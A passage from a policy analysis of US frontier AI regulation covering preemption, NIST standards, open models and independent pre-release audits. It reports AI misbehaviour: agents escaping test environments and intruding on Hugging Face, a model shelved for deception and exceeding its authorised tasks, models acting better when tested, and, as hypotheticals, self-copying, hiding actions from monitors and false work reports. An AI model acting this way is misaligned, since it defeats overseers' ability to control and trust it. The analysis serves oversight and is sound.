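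State laws can nevertheless have effects well beyond the state. A frontier developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule that changes the model also changes it for users in Texas. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), California's choices in implementing SB 53 affect AI governance nationally and around the world.

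### The case for one national rule

This reach gives supporters of preemption a good argument about democracy. If California sets safety rules for everyone's models, people in other states have no vote on them. A federal law would at least come from a Congress in which every state is represented.

Supporters more often argue about cost. In a statement for the Cato Institute, Kevin Frazier warned that the nation's AI hopes would "drown in red tape" if states kept regulating out of fear. Supporters cite privacy law as an example. More than 20 states have enacted comprehensive privacy statutes, according to Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), and the differences raise compliance costs, particularly for smaller firms, which have fewer customers to spread fixed costs over.

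The comparison with privacy law shows that state laws can multiply quickly when Congress does nothing, but it is much less convincing on small firms. A privacy statute can apply to an online shop with a few dozen employees, while California's main duties for frontier developers apply only above $500 million in revenue. A start-up that builds an app on Claude does not have to write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, though it could still suffer indirectly if Anthropic raised its prices or delayed a model because of state rules.

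Cato's other comparison is with the early internet. In a June post for the Cato Institute (2026), Jennifer Huddleston credited a national approach with helping American internet companies become global leaders. She welcomed the Great American AI Act, whatever its details, as a sign that Congress had recognised the shortcomings of both a patchwork of state laws and temporary executive orders. The comparison is only moderately useful, because Congress mostly protected internet companies from legal duties in the 1990s, while Cantwell wants to impose new ones. One national rule and light regulation are separate goals, and a single federal audit requirement could cost a developer more than all three state laws combined.

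In September 2025, Cruz released a "light-touch" plan that could override state rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). With it he released a draft bill for a regulatory "sandbox", which would let companies try out products under relaxed rules.

OpenAI proposed a different route to a single national rule in June 2026. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that AI is starting to show abilities that raise concerns about cyberattacks, biological misuse and autonomy, and already shows early signs of recursive self-improvement. Under the plan, which the company summarised in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), Congress would build a national framework on the "emerging consensus" in state frontier safety laws, make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety, and prepare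 the rest of the government for threats to national security and public safety.

The first part has become known as "reverse federalism". Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology explains in a close reading, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that Congress would write the substance of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states' versions. Khan also points to gaps in the plan.

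Congress could enact reverse federalism quickly, because it would be copying duties that legislators have already debated and companies have begun to carry out. It would change little for the same reason. CSIS found that the successful state bills mirror industry practice, so OpenAI is in effect asking Congress to require nationally much of what leading companies already do, and to stop states from requiring more. Cantwell could accept those duties as a starting point, since she too wants disclosure and incident reports. She would still have to add enforceable NIST standards and pre-release audits to get the rest of her framework.

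### The case for keeping state powers

ARI, Brad Carson's advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that states should keep their full authority until Congress has enacted a strong federal framework and the government has put it into effect. Even then, ARI would accept only narrow preemption of state laws and no "safe harbor", a provision that protects a company from liability if it follows certain rules.

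The delay between enacting a law and putting it into effect is the best reason for ARI's condition. Suppose Congress passed Cantwell's principles in the summer of 2027 and overrode state laws on the same day, and NIST then took two years to finish its standards. Until the summer of 2029, developers would have neither the state duties nor the new federal ones. Congress could avoid this gap by overriding each state duty only once the federal duty replacing it was in force. California's SB 53 already has a limited provision of this kind, which allows state officials to let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

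The catheter case also supports ARI's refusal of a safe harbour. An auditor can miss the same danger the developer missed, and people harmed by the model should not lose their right to sue as a result. Companies can answer that they have less reason to welcome a federal audit if passing it gives them no legal protection. A possible compromise would let a jury treat a passed audit as evidence that the company took care, but not as a complete defence.

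The word "strong" is the weak point in ARI's position, because if Congress has to satisfy every state legislature and advocacy group that its law is strong enough, the states could keep their powers indefinitely and developers would never know when the federal rule was final. But ARI has been fairly specific about what it wants. In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) calls for minimum federal standards that define when a developer's safety framework is adequate, independent checks that developers meet those standards, and federal visibility into how they develop frontier AI. Cantwell's first three principles cover similar ground. If she turned them into a bill without weakening them, ARI would have little reason to call the bill weak, and might accept narrow preemption in return.

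The scope of federal preemption would matter a great deal because Cantwell's framework covers so many subjects. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against job applicants. If Congress passed all six principles and overrode every state law on the same subjects, that protection might disappear along with the state's frontier AI law, even if the federal rule on hiring was only a vague promise of human oversight. Preemption limited to catastrophic risk would leave the hiring protection in place. Frazier praised the White House's March plan partly because states could keep enforcing existing laws that protect children and communities, so even some of Cato's writers do not want Washington to control everything. The FRONTIER Act would also override state law in only three functions and leave states free to regulate how people deploy AI, according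 to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, warned in August that the fight over preemption could overshadow the larger goal of a federal framework (*Congress needs an AI framework now*, Fortune, 2026). The concern is reasonable, but preemption is hard to separate from the framework. Republicans who want one national rule have little else to gain from voting for strict safety standards, and Democrats who gave up state laws first would have less to bargain with.

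The midterm elections probably strengthened that link. Londoño argued in November, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), that members who want "heavy-handed" rules will have to get them past a president who prefers a light touch. He sees an opening for a modest law that addresses the core concerns. Cantwell could instead conclude that, because Trump's administration badly wants to override state laws, she may be able to offer narrow preemption in exchange for some of the standards and testing that he would otherwise veto.

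### What compliance costs would show

Both sides would argue better with figures on how much the second and third state laws add to a company's costs once it already complies with the first. A company's total compliance spending doesn't help much, because a federal law would cost money too.

In a hypothetical example, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue spends $3 million a year complying with one state's law, enough for about ten lawyers and engineers. If each state's law required entirely separate work, three laws would cost $9 million a year, or just under 2% of revenue, and 50 would cost $150 million, or 30%. But if nine-tenths of the work done for the first state could be reused in every other state, 50 laws would cost less than $18 million, about 3.5% of revenue. Londoño's case for a single rule is therefore much stronger if states write conflicting laws than if they keep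 copying California.

Besides staff costs, Congress should ask developers whether they have delayed a model, withheld it from a state or removed a feature because of a state law, and ask start-ups whether such decisions affected them. It would also need to know what the laws achieved, for example whether a report to California led anyone to fix a danger sooner, because even a law that costs little wastes money if it achieves nothing.

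New York's law offers a good chance to collect this evidence. Developers have had to comply with California's law since January 2026, so if New York's takes effect on schedule, they will be able to record how much a second set of duties adds to their compliance burden. Companies asking Congress for preemption have a reason to exaggerate that burden, so CAISI or a congressional auditor would have to check their records. The first full year of results would arrive in early 2028, which may be too late for the Congress that takes office in January 2027 to make much use of them.

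## Should federal safety standards be mandatory?

California's law requires frontier developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but largely lets them decide how much safety the plan provides. Under Cantwell's first principle, NIST would set that level instead. The Senate Commerce Committee release calls for "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based standards", where "risk-based" means that the requirements depend on how much harm a system could do and how likely that harm is.

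### The risks and the safeguards

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, a model does some or all of a hacker's work. It might write a convincing email to a hospital clerk, find a server with an old flaw and copy patient records. The new danger is mostly scale, because a criminal with little skill can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons need different standards. Unlike a nerve agent, a pathogen can spread from person to person. A radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, and might do most of its damage by making a district unusable. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are much harder to get than instructions. An AI model's advice probably matters most for biological weapons, because the materials are cheaper and a lack of practical know-how stops more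 people.

Loss of human control could begin with a model copying itself to computers its developer doesn't know about, or hiding its actions from the people and software that monitor it. Testers would have to measure both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

Cantwell also lists automated improvement and agents escaping secure test environments. AI that improves AI does no harm in itself, but people may approve changes they don't understand, and a model that passed its tests in March could have a far stronger successor by May. A secure test environment is a set of computers that developers isolate so a model's dangerous behaviour can't hurt anyone outside. Taylor (2026) reports in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that in July, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by OpenAI's agents five days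 before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. A standard could require an alarm on every outgoing connection, since checking for alarms is much easier than checking a model's inclinations.

Safeguards would be proportionate to risk, with heightened review for systems that show dangerous capabilities or can improve themselves in ways that "may bypass safety controls". NIST would have to decide how broadly to read that wording. Leading developers already use AI in their own research, so if any such use counted, they would all face constant heightened review. A narrower rule would cover only systems that can change their own training or safeguards without a person's approval.

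NIST would also write separate standards for open-source models and update all its standards regularly. Cantwell does not say how often.

### A hypothetical cyber standard

To write a rule on "AI-enabled cyberattacks", NIST would need a way to measure the capability, a threshold, a list of safeguards and a definition of adequate evidence. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, offers a starting point.

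The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that a model has to break into and take over without human help. AISI deliberately built weak points into its earlier networks, but not into this one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while its older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

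AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities but not which requests they would refuse from a customer. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test therefore doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a well-defended company.

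The standard below is purely an illustration. Neither NIST nor Cantwell has proposed these rules or numbers.

| Part of the standard | Hypothetical rule |
|---|---|
| Capability measure | Run the model 30 times against a hardened network, with its safeguards off, no human help and at most $1,000 of usage per run |
| Threshold | The model takes over the network at least once |
| Required safeguards | Block requests for attacks, check the identity of customers who get a less restricted version, and protect the model's files from theft |
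| Evidence of compliance | Complete records of the runs, the exact version of the model, and 300 attempts by testers to get an attack past the safeguards, all unsuccessful |

Both Astra models would cross this threshold. The number of runs matters more for a weaker model. One that succeeds a tenth of the time has a 28% chance of failing 12 runs in a row (0.9 to the 12th power), so a dozen failures would prove little. The chance of failing all 30 of 30 runs is about 4%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 30 runs would come to roughly $5,000. The network takes more work than the runs, since AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it.

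NIST would have to decide whether to include defenders on the test network. Defenders would make the test more realistic for a large bank, and fewer models would cross the threshold. But many small towns have nobody watching their networks at night, which is a good reason to test without defenders.

The evidence on safeguards is harder to interpret. If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 100 would succeed. But that estimate assumes that attackers choose their methods at random, and real attackers look for one method that works and then share it. NIST would therefore also have to specify how skilled the testers must be and how much time they get, regardless of who checks the results.

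### Who defines safety without a standard

Developers currently set their own risk thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and AISI said its own results supported the rating.

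OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering rating. But no federal standard specified which safeguards a Critical model needs before release, and a competitor could adopt a looser definition or none at all. The November hazard-scale plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, likewise objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

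A binding standard could also help a company that wants to be careful. Without one, a company that spends two months on safeguards may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't and sells a more dangerous product. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, thinks suspicion between competitors is already causing some to cut corners. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, he says he would prefer a federal law that fines companies for violating specific standards and rewards honest reports of mistakes.

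He also lists ways to press companies without such a law, including government purchasing and conditions set by insurers. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, considers purchasing the fastest method. Agencies could refuse to buy an AI system unless it came with evidence from public tests. NIST has run a similar programme since 1995 for cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that encrypt data. Taylor credits that programme with building a market for trustworthy modules.

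Government purchasing rules could get good tests into use before Congress passes anything. But a company could sell a compliant version to the government and a riskier one to everyone else, and the rules wouldn't cover a model the company uses only internally. They are a useful first step but can't replace a legal duty.

### Immature tests

A model can meet the threshold for extra safeguards on one test and miss it on another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can break the security of real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. If NIST required extra safeguards only for models that solved at least one Elite challenge, GPT-6 Astra would be exempt, even though it beat Zero Energy in every completed run.

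Both tests may be sound, because finding a new flaw in a product is a different skill from working through a company's network. Oddly, though, the model did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, as did GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 17% on Hard and 15% on Medium. The labels may fairly reflect what people find difficult, but they are a poor basis for a legal threshold on models.

Cyberattacks are nevertheless one of the easier risks to measure, because testers can see whether a model has taken over a network. Nobody can responsibly release a pathogen to find out whether a model's advice works, so biologists rely on substitutes, such as exam questions or laboratory exercises with harmless organisms. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes building tests for hidden backdoors and for resistance to attack as an open research problem. Testing for loss of control is at least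 as hard, for the reasons above.

The science is still immature, which is a good argument against setting a numerical pass mark for every risk in 2027 but a weak one against requiring companies to secure their test environments or add safeguards to a model that keeps breaking into hardened networks. Congress could make standards binding for those two risks first. For the others, it could require developers to run the best available tests and disclose the results.

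### Ageing rules

AISI estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long human experts would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since surpassed the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the length doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in the two years NIST might need to finish a standard.

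The test networks have become outdated just as fast. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier AISI network, in April, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on the hardest network. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

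An old test can still show that a model is dangerous. But once every new model beats Zero Energy, the test can't distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one, so NIST would have no way to make the safeguards proportionate to the danger.

NIST can be slow, as its work on encryption shows. In 1998 a nonprofit built a machine that could break the government's Data Encryption Standard in under three days. NIST recommended a stronger version the next year but did not withdraw the old standard until 2005. It asked cryptographers for methods that could resist quantum computers in 2016 and published its first standards for them in 2024. Taylor says people trust the results because that process was open, and he is probably right, but AI developers would release many generations of models in eight years.

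If the statute contained only the duty to comply, NIST could review thresholds at least once a year and replace a test within weeks if models had beaten it or learned its answers. NIST should have to publish its reasons for each change, because quick changes would give officials more of the discretion that worries Londoño.

### NIST's money and staff

NIST has little experience regulating companies, but another agency could enforce the standards. NIST already writes encryption standards that federal agencies must follow.

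NIST's resources are a bigger problem. Congress gave it about $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, but $663 million of that was for projects chosen by members of Congress, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The laboratory programmes received $844 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts funding for NIST's AI research and measurement work at $55 million, including $10 million for CAISI.

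For fiscal 2027, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million and to cut the laboratory programmes by 14%. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do everything Trump's AI Action Plan assigns to it, so the request would pay for little more than the minimum. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

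Cantwell's standards would probably cost more than IFP's larger figure, which excludes the cost of writing rules that companies can challenge in court. IFP also assumes that tests can run "for many years" before they need major updates, which, after Zero Energy, looks optimistic for cyber tests.

CAISI's staff is small too. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30, with nothing left for computing. When Cantwell reintroduced S. 3952 in February, a software trade association said in the Senate Commerce Committee announcement that AISI had ten times CAISI's staff. NIST has a few thousand employees, but an expert on concrete or atomic clocks can't easily switch to testing AI agents.

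More money would not make CAISI independent. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. The AP story, carried by ABC News, contrasts CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

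Some Republicans also want more openness. In June, before Cantwell's framework, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). Secrecy would be a bigger problem under binding standards, because a company can't properly challenge a threshold without knowing how NIST chose it. Taylor suggests publishing one set of tests and keeping others classified, which would let outsiders check CAISI's work without revealing every test to attackers.

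### ARI's middle course

ARI thinks principles alone "seldom make for useful legislative text". Under its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, developers would write their own safety frameworks, which would have to meet federal minimums. The blueprint would cover any company that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator could adjust the computing threshold and would eventually replace it with one based on capabilities.

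Each framework would have to deal with five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- hacking
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations
- autonomy, including loss of control

Cantwell's list of catastrophic risks has no counterpart to the fourth. The developer would explain how it tests for each risk, which results trigger safeguards and when it would notify the government.

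Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards once its model succeeds in half its runs on a network like Zero Energy, and a second developer promises them at one run in ten. If the federal minimum requires them at one in five, the first developer has to tighten its framework and the second can keep its own. At the next review, the regulator might lower the threshold to one in ten, since the second developer has shown this is feasible. ARI would let technical requirements change as safety research advances, but never in a way that reduces the margin of safety.

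This system could start sooner than Cantwell's because it begins with tests that developers already run. But a developer might leave a good safeguard out of its framework to keep it from becoming compulsory. Another might publish an expensive one, hoping competitors would have to copy it. The regulator would also have to compare frameworks that use different tests, which requires much of the expertise that CAISI lacks.

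ARI's other proposals are fairly strict. Government examiners would check developers from the start, and developers would file quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research. Officials could halt a dangerous model's development or use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

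ARI's minimums would be as mandatory as Cantwell's standards. The main difference is that developers would write the first draft. That makes sense for loss of control, where nobody yet knows the best test and it helps to let several companies look for one. For cyber, a common test from NIST would be fairer and much easier to check. Cantwell could use both methods without changing her first principle.

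### Open models

Most people call a model open-source if its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training, are public. Researchers can study such a model, and a hospital can use it without sending patient records to an AI company. But anyone can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't monitor its use or cut off a criminal's access.

Most of the safeguards in the hypothetical cyber standard would stop working once a model's files are public. A filter on OpenAI's servers can block an attack, but a user can remove a filter from a downloaded model. Identity checks and protection against theft would also be pointless. A standard for such models therefore has to rely almost entirely on measures taken before release.

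NIST could require testers to spend a set amount, for example $100,000, retraining an open model for attacks and then measure what it can do. It could require developers to remove the most dangerous biology from the training data, though a determined user might put it back. Or developers could offer the model through their own servers for a few months before publishing the weights, giving defenders time to find and patch flaws. After release, a standard could still require the developer to publish warnings and require large model-hosting websites to remove a dangerous model, but neither step would affect the copies people already had.

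If an open model stayed above the threshold after all this, the only reliable safeguard would be to keep its weights private. A firm limit would give developers the "clear guidance" that Cantwell wants. It would also stop American companies from publishing their strongest models while Chinese companies could continue, since NIST's standards don't apply in China.

One answer is to measure how much danger a model adds to what people can already download. If a foreign model with the same hacking capabilities were already public, blocking an American one would achieve little. However, developers could abuse this argument, because each release would make the next, slightly stronger one look harmless. NIST would therefore also need a fixed upper limit, at least for biology. According to IFP, the government still can't say at what point open models pose unacceptable biological risks.

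Keeping weights private would mostly give defenders more time. In 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in AISI's internal cyber tests, and AISI found in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in capability. If they catch up at that pace, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by the summer of 2027, and towns, banks and hospitals would have only until then to fix the flaws it could exploit.

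## Should a model pass an independent audit before release?

Under Cantwell's second principle, outsiders would check frontier models against NIST's standards and keep checking while the models are in use. The strictest requirement is that covered models "should not be released until they have undergone an independent audit", in the Senate Commerce Committee's words, and the audit must confirm that they meet the standards.

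### Testing and auditing

Testers measure what a model does, and an auditor decides whether that meets a standard. Suppose testers give an agent 400 office tasks and it gives a false report of its work in six of them. If the standard allows false reports in no more than 1% of tasks, the limit is four and the auditor fails the model. But a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce six or more false reports in 400 tasks about a fifth of the time by chance, so the standard must also include a rule for close results. The auditor would also check the testing, including whether the testers had the version the company plans to sell and whether anyone left failed runs out of the records.

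Some audits, such as the FRONTIER Act's annual check on safety plans, involve little or no testing of the model. Rep. Trahan's office says in *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) that the developer would publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, contrasts checking whether a laboratory kept its word with an "independent crash test" of its products. Cantwell's audit would need results from this kind of product testing as evidence, but the auditor would judge them against a federal standard.

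The Democratic committee aide suggested to Roll Call that national security experts could test for weapons risks and outsiders could test for deception and escape. This split makes sense, because judging whether a model's advice on a nuclear trigger would work requires secret knowledge of how to build one. Studying deception doesn't require such secrets, and private organisations already do it. Cyberattacks don't clearly belong to either group, because the NSA and private firms both test models' hacking skills. The aide's examples suggest a larger role for private testers than the Senate Commerce Committee's July release, which stressed federal leadership.

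If an agency runs the classified tests and an auditor does the rest, the agency may be willing to say only that a model failed, without explaining how. The auditor would have to take the agency's word for it, and the developer couldn't challenge the result unless Congress let a judge or some of the developer's staff see the evidence.

### One model on its way to release

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and wants to start selling it on 1 May. Its own engineers start using it on 5 March, eight weeks before any customer can.

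The committee's sentence about audits leaves unclear whether this internal use counts as release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late and could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, a problem that arose much earlier in development. An agent inside the company might start running copies of itself without permission, or tamper with its successor. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to do more work inside AI companies, but OpenAI's agents did escape during testing. But Congress can't treat every internal run as a release, because developers have to run a model to test it. It might work to count a model as released once staff give it access to the company's own code or to the internet.

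On 10 March the company looks for an auditor. By then, someone must have decided which auditors are qualified and who pays them, but Cantwell has not yet said who will make those decisions. If the audit starts on 15 March and takes 60 days, the company launches two weeks late even if the model passes the first time. If every qualified auditor is busy until mid-April, the launch slips to mid-June.

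A deadline for the audit would help, but what happens when the auditor misses it matters just as much. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), points out that this requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Developers would benefit if CAISI stayed short of staff. Without a deadline, the shortage would hurt developers instead, and a hostile official could delay a model for months by doing nothing. A fair compromise might be a fixed period that the auditor can extend once, with written reasons, after which the developer can ask a court to order a decision.

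Suppose the model passes and goes on sale in mid-May. In June a user finds a way around its safeguards and the company trains a better filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If every change required a new audit, customers would have to keep using the old filter for another two months. If no change required one, the company could get a cautious version through the audit, then give it riskier tools and continue to advertise the pass. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises concerns about this kind of result, warning that a poorly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

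The FRONTIER Act's rules on public reports cover new models and any model that a developer has "substantially modified". An audit rule would need a more exact standard. It could let developers release safety fixes immediately and have them checked afterwards, but require a new audit when extra training or new tools noticeably raise a model's scores on capability tests. The continuous testing in Cantwell's framework could supply those scores.

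### METR inside Anthropic

Outsiders have already worked inside frontier companies, so deep access is at least practical. In a pilot run by the research organisation METR in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the access was given, assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

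Anthropic went further in the autumn when it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

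Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

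In the spring pilot, by contrast, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the exceptions noted in its report. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since a company's methods for speeding up research are among its most valuable secrets. But auditors would need to examine those methods to enforce a standard on automated improvement, one of the catastrophic risks on Cantwell's list. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, even though they have good reason to want to check it.

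Congress could partly solve this by letting a company keep its secrets out of the published report but requiring it to show them to the agency that enforces the standards. That agency could then check whether the evidence supported the auditor's decision.

Some experts doubt that auditors should work inside companies at all. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he says that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none, and auditors can hardly question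 staff for weeks without getting to know them. Rotating auditors every year or two would reduce the risk, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

Edwards also predicted in September that redactions would be more political and commercial than technical. The reason Anthropic gave in November fits her prediction, but it also fits a sincere wish not to speed up a dangerous race, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

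### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

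The assessors have fairly narrow tasks. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task to get a high score). OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers couldn't tell whether Apollo reported no problems because it had found none or because OpenAI had not let it look.

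Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he thought the company seemed to be retreating from Altman's pledge to the weaker commitments in the White House accord, and hoped he was wrong.

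None of these teams is doing the kind of audit Cantwell wants, because they have no federal standard to apply and no power to delay a release. Still, their schedules suggest that the few weeks before a launch are probably too short to audit every risk thoroughly, since six specialists have four months to study one kind. Auditors would have to start during training and have most of the evidence by the time the model was ready. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

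### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer's own tests can stop a release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

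Opponents of compulsory audits can fairly cite this case, because a company with a strong financial reason to release a model found a problem and held the model back, though no law required it to. Supporters can cite it too, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so its customers waited only a few extra weeks for an upgrade.

However, OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and decided what to do about the result, two months after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. A company under less scrutiny might have released the same model. Other developers may have had no one in a position to object. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks and gave seven of them 0% for involving internal auditors. The scores reflect what the companies had written down by late 2025, and six companies have since promised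 separate internal checks under the White House accord. An outside audit would add little at a company with good tests and managers who act on the results, but Congress can't know in advance which companies those are.

### Delay, cost and the shortage of auditors

Waiting for an audit would probably cost a developer far more than the audit itself. If six people worked on an audit for eight weeks at $350,000 a year each, the Institute for Progress's estimate for CAISI's technical staff, their labour would cost about $320,000. If the new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, a two-week delay would cost $70 million in sales. A developer in that position would pay for a much larger team to save even a few days.

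The bigger difficulty is finding enough auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each released six new versions a year, they would need 30 audits a year. A team that needs eight weeks for each audit could do about six a year, so five teams of six people, 30 in total, would be enough. But Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team's, role for role. If each team had to cover 30 roles instead of six, the same audits would take 150 experts, and AI companies would like to hire them too.

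New versions also arrive quickly. OpenAI planned one flagship model for October and released another in mid-November, so an eight-week audit of the first could still be under way when the second was ready. Auditors would need to reuse much of their earlier work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important, as well as access. With repeatable tests, a small team could rerun most of the last audit and spend its time on what had changed. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that outside auditors also need data and computing power that the companies control. A bill would therefore have to make developers provide both.

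Delaying release by a few weeks is reasonable for models that could help someone start a pandemic or hack into hospitals, particularly if the developer plans to publish the weights. The case for holding back a model until it passes is weaker for loss of control, at least for now, because without a reliable test an auditor could delay a model and still not know whether it was safe.

### Who chooses and pays the auditors

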